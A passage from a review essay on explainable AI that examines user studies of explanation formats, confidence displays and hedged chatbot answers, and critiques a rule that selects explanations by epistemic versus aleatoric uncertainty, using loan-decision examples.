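The format people chose depended heavily on the outcome. They seldom chose a counterfactual for a granted loan, but for a refused one they chose it about as often as a ranking. The stakes shifted this choice by only 3 points for granted loans and 8 for refused ones, and both shifts are within the uncertainty of the estimates. The preference for specific or general inputs hardly changed with the stakes or the outcome, so neither is likely to explain why people wanted specific inputs for loans and general ones for advertisements.

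An applicant whose loan is approved has little use for a counterfactual explanation, but she might like to know what else she could have had. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) proposes semifactual explanations for this purpose, such as telling her that she could work fewer hours and still get the loan. People found these more useful than counterfactuals when the loan was approved. Both kinds of explanation describe a change, so counterfactuals may be less useful after good news because the change they describe is unwanted.

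The clearest sign that stakes affect people's preferences is in the number of inputs an explanation lists. People preferred six inputs to three for a refused mortgage, but hardly cared which they got for a refused laptop loan. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time if stakes made no difference. But the table has six comparisons between small and large loans, so one such result is not very surprising. Granted loans also showed no such gap, and Ramon and colleagues neither predicted nor tested the gap for refused loans.

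There is therefore very little evidence that the stakes affect which explanations people prefer, even though comparing loans with films seems to show that they do. People may want somewhat more detail when a bank refuses them a large loan, but there is no good evidence that they want a different kind of explanation. The experiment might have missed a real effect, because each participant saw only one size of loan and had nothing to compare it with. Participants also chose on behalf of an imaginary customer, and results for a mortgage may not apply to a cancer diagnosis. A study that varied only the seriousness of a diagnosis could find a larger effect.

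The evidence on length counts more clearly against the view that explanations should be selective. People preferred explanations with six inputs in three of the four loan cases and were indifferent in the fourth. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, also found that people preferred longer explanations. People preferred explanations such as "even if you asked for double the loan amount, you would still be accepted" when they also gave the reason, such as a good credit score. Neither study shows that longer explanations are always better, since six inputs is still a short list. Ramon and colleagues also measured only preference, not whether an explanation made anyone accept a decision.

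### What people want to do with an explanation

The outcome may matter because it changes what people want to do next. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, interviewed 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI, for about an hour each. The interviews covered four tasks: estimating the price of a house, checking the risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and using a bird-recognition tool to prepare for an important exam. For each task, Jin and colleagues gave participants various goals and asked them to choose and rank cards that showed different kinds of explanation. Participants could choose several cards for each goal. These are the results for four of the goals:

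| Goal | Number of responses | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Similar cases | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to trust the AI | 38 | 45% | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| Deal with an unexpected prediction | 46 | 61% | 28% | 54% | 33% |
| Improve your own predicted result | 22 | 50% | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| Write a report | 14 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 86% |

People who wanted a better result clearly preferred counterfactuals, but people deciding whether to trust the AI liked them least of the four kinds of explanation. One participant liked the counterfactual for diabetes because it was "telling you what to do to decrease your risk". People seeking a better result ignored explanations based on things they couldn't control. Participants liked feature importance because they could compare the model's ranking with their own, and similar cases because people also reason by comparison, as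 when they judge a house's price by those of neighbouring houses. Rules seemed simple and close to how a person would explain something.

Some participants wanted less information at first, with more available on request. They suggested hiding the less important inputs, or showing only the part of a rule that applied to their own case. This could be a compromise between the short explanations that are commonly recommended and the complete ones that Ahn and Alikhani's participants preferred.

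For the roof loan, these results suggest giving the applicant a counterfactual and giving the loan officer feature importance, similar cases or a rule. The applicant has the same amount at stake whoever reads the explanation, so a system that chose explanations by stakes alone would give both people the same kind.

The interviews can't show whether stakes matter too, because Jin and colleagues chose four critical tasks. The percentages are also rough, since they come from 32 people and some goals came up only in certain tasks. Improving a result, for example, came up only in the house and health tasks.

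Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, found a similar pattern in much less serious situations. They showed 17 people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something confusing, such as dimming the lights in a meeting room. A causal explanation gave the reason (only one person was in the room), while a counterfactual gave a way to change it (the lights would be at full brightness if somebody connected a device to the projector). People preferred neither kind overall. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation, and more strongly when the explanation suggested something they could do. They preferred causal explanations when they were short of time, and rated their language much clearer, at an average of 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94 for counterfactuals.

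The researchers recruited these 17 people through personal contacts, so the results are only suggestive. But the participants wanted counterfactual explanations when they had something to fix, even when the problem was as minor as a dim meeting room.

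## How the model's confidence and the user's own certainty change acceptance

Research on stakes has mostly measured which explanations people like, while research on confidence more often measures whether they accept the model's prediction, because confidence numbers are meant to help users make that decision.

### Adding a confidence number to an explanation

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, ran an online experiment with 86 people. Participants read that a retirement village had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of coronary heart disease, and each of them judged four residents. For a resident such as a 76-year-old woman who smokes ten cigarettes a day, the steps were:

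1. The participant read her details, guessed whether she was at risk and rated how sure they were.
2. The participant saw the AI's prediction (at risk) and an explanation: her age and her high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, outweighed her good blood pressure.
3. The participant rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction.
4. The participant saw how confident the AI was, either 90% or 65%.
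5. The participant rated their acceptance again.

The change between the two ratings shows what the confidence number added. One group of 29 people saw only the percentage. Another 28 also saw it as a frequency: out of 200 residents like her, the AI had correctly predicted that 180 were at risk. The last 29 saw the percentage, rated their acceptance, then saw the frequency and rated it once more. These are the average changes from the first rating:

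| | AI 90% confident | AI 65% confident |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw one format | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| People who saw both formats | +0.53 | −0.51 |

In both rows, the difference between 90% and 65% is highly significant. Showing 65% lowered acceptance even though a model that is right 65% of the time is much better than a coin toss. Before they saw a number, people had presumably assumed that the AI was more reliable than that. If acceptance rises steadily with the percentage, showing about 75% would have left it unchanged. This is a rough estimate from only two percentages, but the real model behind the predictions was right for only 69% of its test cases, so people who see no number may well trust it too much.

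The participants liked having the information even when it made them more doubtful. Zukerman and Maruf asked the people who saw one format whether it would help them decide whether to accept the prediction, and whether it would make the explanation more complete. Of the 228 answers to each question, 84% were yes to the first and 82% were yes to the second. Half of the answers were about predictions with 65% confidence, so even if everyone had said yes to the first question for the 90% predictions, at least two thirds of the answers for the 65% predictions must also have been yes. A confidence figure can therefore make an explanation more acceptable and the prediction less acceptable.

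People who saw both formats strongly preferred the frequency. When asked which format better helped them decide, for example, they chose the frequency 90 times and the percentage alone 10 times. But the frequency was always shown second and gave more information, since it included the percentage. The groups that saw only one format did not differ significantly in their ratings.

The frequency format also hinted at epistemic uncertainty, because it gave the number of similar residents as either 200 or 20. Among the 28 people who saw only this format, acceptance rose by 0.43 with 200 similar residents and fell by 0.23 with 20. This reaction seems sensible, since a prediction based on more similar people has more evidence behind it. However, the difference was not significant among the people who saw both formats.

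The design also can't isolate the effect of the number of similar residents. To keep the task short, Zukerman and Maruf used only four of the eight possible combinations of prediction, confidence and group size. The larger group always came with an at-risk prediction at 90% or a not-at-risk prediction at 65%, and the smaller group with an at-risk prediction at 65% or a not-at-risk prediction at 90%. If people paid more attention to the confidence number when the prediction was bad news, the results would look the same as if group size had affected them.

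Participants also rated their own concern about heart disease, which had no significant effect on their first acceptance rating or on how much it changed. Because personal concern is related to stakes, this is some evidence that stakes don't affect acceptance, but it is weak because the participants were online workers judging fictional residents, and their mistakes affected no one. Zukerman and Maruf also tested only whether concerned people changed their ratings more in one direction, not whether they reacted more strongly to the difference between 90% and 65%.

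The experiment also can't show whether the percentages improved decisions, because Zukerman and Maruf made them up instead of calculating them for each resident. Everyone got the same kind of explanation, whereas the experiments in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, varied both the kind of explanation and the AI's uncertainty.

### How people learn what a number means

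Zukerman and Maruf's participants never found out whether the AI was right, so they could only rely on their existing sense of what the percentages meant. Regular users can compare the percentages with what actually happens. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well 200 participants did this.

On each of 50 trials, participants watched colored dots for one second. They then saw which color the AI thought was more common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The colors were in fact equally common, so watching the dots didn't help. Participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy, and they got feedback after every answer. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant different things:

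| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, and eventually did as well as the standard group. They found a reversed confidence signal much harder to correct for. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in that group were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

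Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. A person turns the confidence *c* on the screen into a belief *v* about how likely the AI is to be right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust, or how much the person believes the AI regardless of the number it shows, and *w* is how strongly they respond to that number. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the error. For example, if someone in the overconfident group thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right and it is wrong, the error is −0.7. The estimated learning rate for baseline trust in this situation was 0.46, so *b* falls by about 0.32. The change in *w* has its own learning rate and also depends on the number shown.

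The average estimates for *b* and *w* imply that, at the start, a person who saw the AI report 60% confidence believed it had about a 70% chance of being right. After 50 trials, people who saw the same 60% put that chance at about 80% in the standard group, 97% in the underconfident group and 32% in the overconfident group.

A loan officer would find this much harder to learn. He may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and he never finds out whether the people he refused would have repaid. If he refuses everyone the model predicts will default, he gets no feedback on those predictions. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they did not test this. Their participants also had no opinion about the dots, whereas a loan officer can form his own opinion of an applicant by reading the file.

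### Chatbots that express doubt in words

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of showing a number. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Three of the four groups also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

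| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy, compared with no hedges. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to less overreliance. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant.

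Agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw first-person hedges and those who saw impersonal ones, so a chatbot's doubts may work in either wording. Within each group, the gap in agreement between hedged and other answers was larger with impersonal hedges. People who saw these agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the others, a significant difference. With first-person hedges, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant. The wording clearly affected only willingness to use the AI, which was lower with first-person hedges.

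Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same for hedged answers (75.7%) as for unhedged ones (73.6%), and well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. General caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time, and the people who had no AI were the most accurate. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges could instead make people reject correct answers.

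How confidently an answer is worded also affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's", although a designer might think these two phrases interchangeable. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase, so smaller differences between phrases may be due to chance.

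None of this helps users much if a model expresses the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Li and Steyvers' participants could adjust to an overconfident AI because its confidence was still higher when it was right. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, citing Kim and colleagues, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

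A later study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), shows one way that uncertainty information can backfire. Its 192 participants received similar medical questions and the same set of chatbot answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

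Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without uncertainty information. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked the answers less. They clicked on the links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the diagram clear enough to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, that was a mistake, because accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

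The single score for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement either. This doesn't contradict Zukerman and Maruf, whose numbers raised acceptance for some predictions and lowered it for others, for an average change of only about 0.1 points. An experiment that averages over high and low confidence can easily miss the effect of confidence. The displays that Villavicencio and colleagues compared also had different layouts, and the highlighted words used a different method of estimating uncertainty from the other two. Highlighting may therefore have increased agreement because of how it looked rather than because it was more detailed.

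### When the prediction surprises the user

Users often have an opinion before they see the prediction, and it can matter more than the model's confidence. Zukerman and Maruf's participants gave an average first rating of 5.85 to predictions that matched their own guess and 4.00 to predictions that did not (6.05 and 4.24 among those who later saw both formats). The gap of more than 1.8 points is about twice the difference between showing 90% confidence and showing 65%. This comparison is less reliable than the one for confidence because whether participants agreed with the AI was not random. For example, the predictions may have been less convincing for the residents whose risk was hard to guess.

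Among people who saw both formats, the uncertainty information slightly narrowed the gap. Acceptance fell by 0.27 for predictions that matched their guess and rose by 0.32 for those that did not. Zukerman and Maruf think the information made people rely less on their own first impression. But some of this narrowing would happen anyway, because someone who has given a 6 has little room to go up and someone who has given a 2 has little room to go down. In the groups that saw only one format, the change did not depend significantly on whether the prediction matched the guess.

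If people resist surprising predictions, an explanation could address the surprise. Maruf and colleagues tested this with 83 people, who played either the director of a childcare center or a sales representative for a phone company. The AI predicted which children would get a place or which customers would leave. Participants guessed the outcome, saw the prediction, and compared two explanations of it.

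The basic explanation gave only the factors behind the prediction. The contrastive one began with what somebody might reasonably have expected. For example, children whose current childcare is good usually go on the waiting list, and only 11% get priority. But when the parents' jobs are also demanding and the child's health is average, nearly all of them get priority. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5, of how willing people were to act on the prediction:

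| | Contrastive | Basic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare, prediction matched the guess | 3.64 | 3.41 | 0.23 |
| Childcare, prediction did not match | 3.40 | 2.87 | 0.53 |
| Phone company, prediction matched the guess | 3.14 | 3.17 | −0.03 |
| Phone company, prediction did not match | 3.25 | 2.83 | 0.42 |

The contrastive explanation had a significant advantage in every row except the third. Its ratings changed little when the prediction surprised users, while those of the basic explanation fell by 0.54 for childcare and 0.34 for the phone company. This fits Winikoff's suggestion that a contrastive explanation helps when it addresses the alternative the person had in mind, which here was often their own guess.

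For the phone company, people also preferred the contrastive explanation only when the prediction surprised them. When it didn't, a system could use the basic explanation, which was half as long. For childcare, the contrastive explanation was better whether or not the prediction surprised people, although those who had guessed correctly thought it contained more irrelevant or misleading information. A bank could apply this by asking the loan officer for a guess first and adding a contrast only if the model's prediction differed.

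Maruf and colleagues tested the matching and non-matching cases separately, so they did not establish that the advantage of the contrastive explanation depends on surprise. The advantage was larger after a surprise in both settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The non-matching cases also include people who could not decide on a guess and so may not have been surprised. The contrastive explanations were also longer, at about 60 words compared with about 29 for the basic ones, so people may have wanted more information after a surprise rather than a contrast in particular.

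An explanation that makes a surprised user more willing to act on a prediction helps only if the prediction is right. The prediction may surprise the officer because he has noticed something in the file that the model has no information about. Maruf and colleagues did not measure whether the contrastive explanations helped people tell good predictions from bad ones.

### When users doubt their own judgment

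A user can also have no strong opinion because the outcome is hard for anyone to predict. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, had 609 people run an imaginary bread store. In each round, they decided how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of the participants and between 50 and 950 for the others, but none of them knew these limits. For 30 rounds, most participants first made their own estimate, then saw an AI's recommendation and chose between the two.

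People followed the AI more often when demand was unpredictable (48.3% of rounds) than when it was steady (37.5%), but they trusted it less afterwards, with an average rating of 3.82 out of 7 compared with 4.82. Altintas and colleagues suggest that unpredictable demand made people more aware of their own limits, so they relied more on the AI. Trust may have been lower because even the best possible order often looks wrong when demand swings by hundreds of loaves.

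Participants could also have earned 27% more by always following the AI when demand was unpredictable, compared with 3% more when it was steady. They may have noticed this and followed the AI because it was useful, not because they doubted themselves. Altintas and colleagues did not measure how sure people were of their own estimates, so the experiment can't separate these reasons.

Some participants also got an explanation of why the AI made its recommendations, how it calculated them, or both. People who got both explanations followed the AI about 9 percentage points less often than people who got none. Altintas and colleagues think that seeing the calculation made people believe they could do better themselves. That would be unfortunate, since over 90% of participants earned less than the AI.

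The effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between steady and unpredictable demand, but the estimates are imprecise, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The explanations also described how the AI works in general rather than why it made a particular recommendation, unlike the explanation a bank would put in the woman's file.

All these participants were amateurs at the task, whereas *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* studied professionals, though only 16 of them, all at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts as part of their job, and four were nurses. They first used an AI's forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed only a line, and another added a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was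 less certain.

The uncertainty band made participants less confident in their decisions, with an average rating of 3.94 out of 7, compared with 5.00 without it. Lower confidence would be reasonable if they had understood the uncertainty, but most had not. When asked to name the most or least uncertain days, many picked the days when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest, even though a note explained how to read it. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Zukerman and Maruf's participants had been much more positive about uncertainty information, but they saw a plain number for a single prediction.

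In the second part, participants accepted or rejected six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with explanations and once without. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their questionnaire ratings of the system did not differ significantly. In interviews, however, eleven participants welcomed the explanations and five said they felt more willing to follow the advice. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and some participants didn't notice them.

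More confident participants accepted fewer suggestions. The correlation was strong without explanations (−0.67) but not significant with them (−0.35). The difference between the two correlations is not significant either, so there is no good evidence that explanations made confident experts more open to advice. Participants rated their confidence only after accepting or rejecting the suggestions, so it is unclear whether confidence led planners to reject advice or sticking to their own plan made them more confident. Knowing the ward well might also make a manager both more confident and less likely to accept suggestions, whatever the AI shows.

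## A rule that chooses the explanation by the kind of uncertainty

Besides showing users how sure the model is, a system can use the uncertainty of a prediction to choose the explanation. Zhu and colleagues propose a rule in which the kind of uncertainty determines which explanation, if any, the user sees.

### The rule and the reasons for it

The system chooses between three responses:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, it withholds the explanation and shows a message that the model lacks data.
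2. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual.
3. If both are low, it shows feature importance.

The beekeeper would get the message about missing data, and the woman with 400 near-twins would get a counterfactual. A teacher with twenty years in the same job whose near-twins nearly all repaid would get feature importance.

Zhu and colleagues withhold the beekeeper's explanation because SHAP values and counterfactuals explain the model, which is in effect a summary of its data. Where there is little data, an explanation of the model may be irrelevant to the case. They treat the lack of data as an explanation in itself, worded as "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training".

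That message gives the officer a reason to doubt the prediction but doesn't explain why the model predicted a refusal. He still sees the prediction, because the rule withholds only the explanation. Suppose the model counted it against the beekeeper that he is paid only twice a year. An officer who knows how beekeepers earn their money would spot the mistake if he saw the explanation, but the rule would hide the explanation from him.

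The woman's case is different because the model has plenty of similar files with mixed outcomes. Zhu and colleagues expect that a feature-importance explanation would need many inputs in such a case, which would make it long and ambiguous. But somebody much like her probably had the other outcome, so a counterfactual should need only a small change in her file to flip the prediction.

Nearly all the cases most like the teacher's had the same outcome. Zhu and colleagues expect that a few inputs are enough to explain such a prediction, and that the explanation would hardly change if the case were slightly different.

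The rule doesn't define "high", so a designer has to pick a cut-off for each kind of uncertainty, and the choice could matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations the system would withhold at different epistemic cut-offs, but they don't recommend one.

The explanation the rule gives an applicant also depends on what information the model uses about all applicants. Adding each applicant's rent might reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that adding inputs often increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model then needs more data. The woman could therefore stop getting an explanation after the bank adds useful information to its files.

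### Calculating the two kinds of uncertainty

One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train a group of models, called an ensemble, on different random samples of the data and compare their predictions. Zhu and colleagues use a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with formulas from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020).

The formulas measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, where one has probability *p*, the entropy is:

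H(*p*) = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. If model *k* gives the probability *p*ₖ, there are *K* models, and their average probability is *p̄*, then:

- Total uncertainty = H(*p̄*)
- Aleatoric uncertainty = (H(*p*₁) + H(*p*₂) + … + H(*p*_K)) / *K*
- Epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

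Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the additional uncertainty that arises because those predictions differ.

For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits, and so does one that gives 0.05. Here are three simple cases:

| What the models predict | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | What the user would see |
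|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | Counterfactual |
| Half say 0.95 and half say 0.05 | 50% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Message about missing data |
| All say 0.95 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | Feature importance |

The rule distinguishes cases where all the models are undecided from cases where they are split into two confident, opposing groups. A system that showed only confidence would show 50% in both.

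The same can happen at 58%. If every model gives the woman a 58% chance of default, her aleatoric uncertainty is 0.98 and her epistemic uncertainty is 0. If half the models give the beekeeper 95% and the other half give him 21%, his average is also 58%, but his aleatoric uncertainty is only about 0.51 and his epistemic uncertainty is about 0.47.

### When the calculation misjudges a case

These formulas detect disagreement, which isn't the same as ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a model that has no information about a case, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. All of its uncertainty should be epistemic, but the formulas give 0.72 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 for epistemic. With those values, the system might well show a counterfactual even though the model has no information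 about the case.

The models can also agree because they share a flaw. If every tree in the forest groups the beekeeper with people who have just started a job, the trees will give similar predictions, and his epistemic uncertainty will look low even if the bank has seen few beekeepers.

Wimmer and colleagues found similar problems when they trained image-recognition models on between 1% and 100% of the available data. More data of the same kind should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but in three of four comparisons the estimate of it started high and fell as they added data. A shortage of data can therefore be mistaken for mixed outcomes, and the rule gives opposite instructions for the two.

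Zhu and colleagues also tried two uncertainty estimates based on distance, which should be better at detecting an unusual case like the beekeeper. The centroid estimate measures how far a case is from the average case for each possible outcome. The neighbour estimate uses the seven most similar training cases, and its epistemic part rises when even these are far away.

Another problem is that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on a standard set of small photographs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), it reached 0.91 for one model. If the correlation is this high, most cases with high aleatoric uncertainty also have high epistemic uncertainty, so the system would withhold most of the explanations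 that should have been counterfactuals.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that the two estimates can be highly correlated without being wrong, because the true uncertainties may be correlated in some datasets. But part of the correlation seems to come from the method. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes it to the usual practice of calculating both estimates from the same predicted probabilities. Training separate parts of the model to produce each estimate reduced the correlation substantially.

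Low uncertainty of both kinds doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods of estimating uncertainty on data for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. Most methods tracked how widely the plausible answers were spread but missed the model's bias. A model that is too simple can be wrong in the same way every time and still have low epistemic uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues' rule would then provide a feature-importance explanation, perhaps a very stable one, for a systematically wrong prediction. Wizgall and colleagues predicted numbers rather than classes, so the methods may rank differently for loan decisions.

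### What Zhu and colleagues measured

Zhu and colleagues tested their reasoning on ten small public datasets of 150 to 596 cases each, covering subjects such as tumours, wines and sonar signals. For every dataset, they explained the same type of model, which finds the seven training cases most similar to a new case and predicts their most common class.

They used the nearest training case from a class other than the predicted one as the counterfactual, and measured how far it was from the case being explained. A short distance means the two cases differ only slightly. For the woman, the counterfactual would be the most similar past applicant who repaid.

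For feature importance, they measured how much the SHAP values change when the case changes slightly. If φ(*x*) is the list of SHAP values for case *x*, the instability of the explanation is:

L(*x*) = the largest value of ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x′*)‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖ among cases *x′* close to *x*

The double bars stand for distance. If moving a case by 0.05 changes its SHAP values by 0.2, the ratio is 4. The method samples about 30 points within 0.1 of the case and keeps the largest ratio, so a high value means very similar applicants could get quite different explanations.

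They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show whether two measures put the cases in the same order. If the rule is right about counterfactuals, cases with higher aleatoric uncertainty should have closer ones, so the correlations should be negative. These are the averages over 100 random splits of each dataset:

| Dataset | Ensemble estimate | Centroid estimate | Neighbour estimate |
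|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −0.29 | −0.52 | −0.83 |
| Ecoli | −0.13 | −0.21 | −0.53 |
| Glass | **0.15** | −0.27 | −0.55 |
| Heart | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.79 |
| Ionosphere | **0.30** | −0.04 | −0.61 |
| Iris | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| Liver | −0.11 | −0.38 | −0.82 |
| Parkinson | −0.69 | −0.66 | −0.89 |
| Sonar | −0.07 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| Wine | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.45 |

With the ensemble estimate, the correlation has the wrong sign for Glass and Ionosphere and is close to zero for several other datasets. The average is −0.18, compared with −0.40 for the centroid estimate and −0.69 for the neighbour estimate.

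Zhu and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant for every dataset, but this is weak evidence. The test measures only whether a correlation differs from zero, so even the two with the wrong sign count as significant. The p-values also seem to treat 100 random splits of the same cases as new data. For wine, the p-value for the neighbour estimate is about 10⁻²⁷⁵, although the dataset contains only 178 wines.

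For feature importance, the correlations should be positive, because the rule assumes that SHAP explanations become less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rises. Zhu and colleagues used only five splits here, since SHAP values take a long time to compute. They calculated each correlation twice, first for all the test cases and then without the 30% that had the highest epistemic uncertainty. The arrows show the change:

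| Dataset | Ensemble estimate | Centroid estimate | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.36 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.43 |
| Ecoli | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Glass | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.53 |
| Heart | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.21 → 0.48 |
| Ionosphere | 0.15 → 0.30 | 0.05 → 0.11 | −0.30 → 0.18 |
| Iris | 0.56 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
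| Liver | 0.23 → 0.32 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| Parkinson | 0.41 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Sonar | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.05 → 0.19 | −0.15 → −0.05 |
| Wine | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.38 | −0.31 → 0.52 |

Removing these cases raised the average correlation for the neighbour estimate from 0.21 to 0.43, but made little difference for the centroid estimate (0.20 to 0.24) and lowered the average for the ensemble estimate (0.32 to 0.27). So only one of the three estimates gives good support for putting epistemic uncertainty first in the rule. Most of the remaining correlations are also modest, so aleatoric uncertainty gives a rough indication of how stable a SHAP explanation will be, but many individual cases will be exceptions.

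The evidence for withholding explanations is even thinner, because it consists of two examples. In the Glass dataset, the test case with the highest epistemic uncertainty was an outlier on the two inputs that SHAP ranked as most important. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the counterfactual for the most uncertain image made no sense. Zhu and colleagues trained the digit model on only 2,000 of the 60,000 available images to keep it from being too good for the purpose. The examples show that an explanation can be useless when data are scarce, but they don't show how often this happens or how many good explanations the system would withhold along with the bad ones.

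### Whether a close counterfactual is a good one

The link between aleatoric uncertainty and distance is largely to be expected, because aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes mix, and the nearest case of another class is bound to be close there.

The neighbour estimate is almost automatically linked to the distance to the counterfactual. If one of the seven nearest cases belongs to another class, the estimate goes up, and the counterfactual can be no farther away than that neighbour. If all seven belong to the predicted class, the estimate tends to be low, and the counterfactual must be farther away than all of them. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the strong correlations that local estimates are better for choosing counterfactuals, but the correlations may be strong only because both measures use the same neighbours. The ensemble estimate is a more independent test because it comes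 from a separate random forest, and it gives the weakest results.

Zhu and colleagues also describe close counterfactuals as robust and stable, which is a different property. Suppose the nearest applicant who repaid earned $2,000 more than the woman. If her income had been $300 lower, the nearest repaid applicant might instead have been someone who borrowed $3,000 less. That trivial difference would change the advice from earning more to borrowing less. Closeness limits this problem, since both applicants must be similar to her. But near a boundary, a small change can also flip the prediction, and then she would need a counterfactual for an approval instead of a refusal.

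They could have checked this by making small changes to each case and measuring how much its counterfactual changed, as they did for SHAP values. Instead, they judged counterfactuals by distance and feature importance by stability. Their results suggest that SHAP explanations are less stable and counterfactuals are closer in mixed regions than elsewhere. Neither result shows that a counterfactual is better than a SHAP explanation for the same case. To show that the best kind of explanation depends on uncertainty, they would have to judge both kinds by the same standard at low and high uncertainty.

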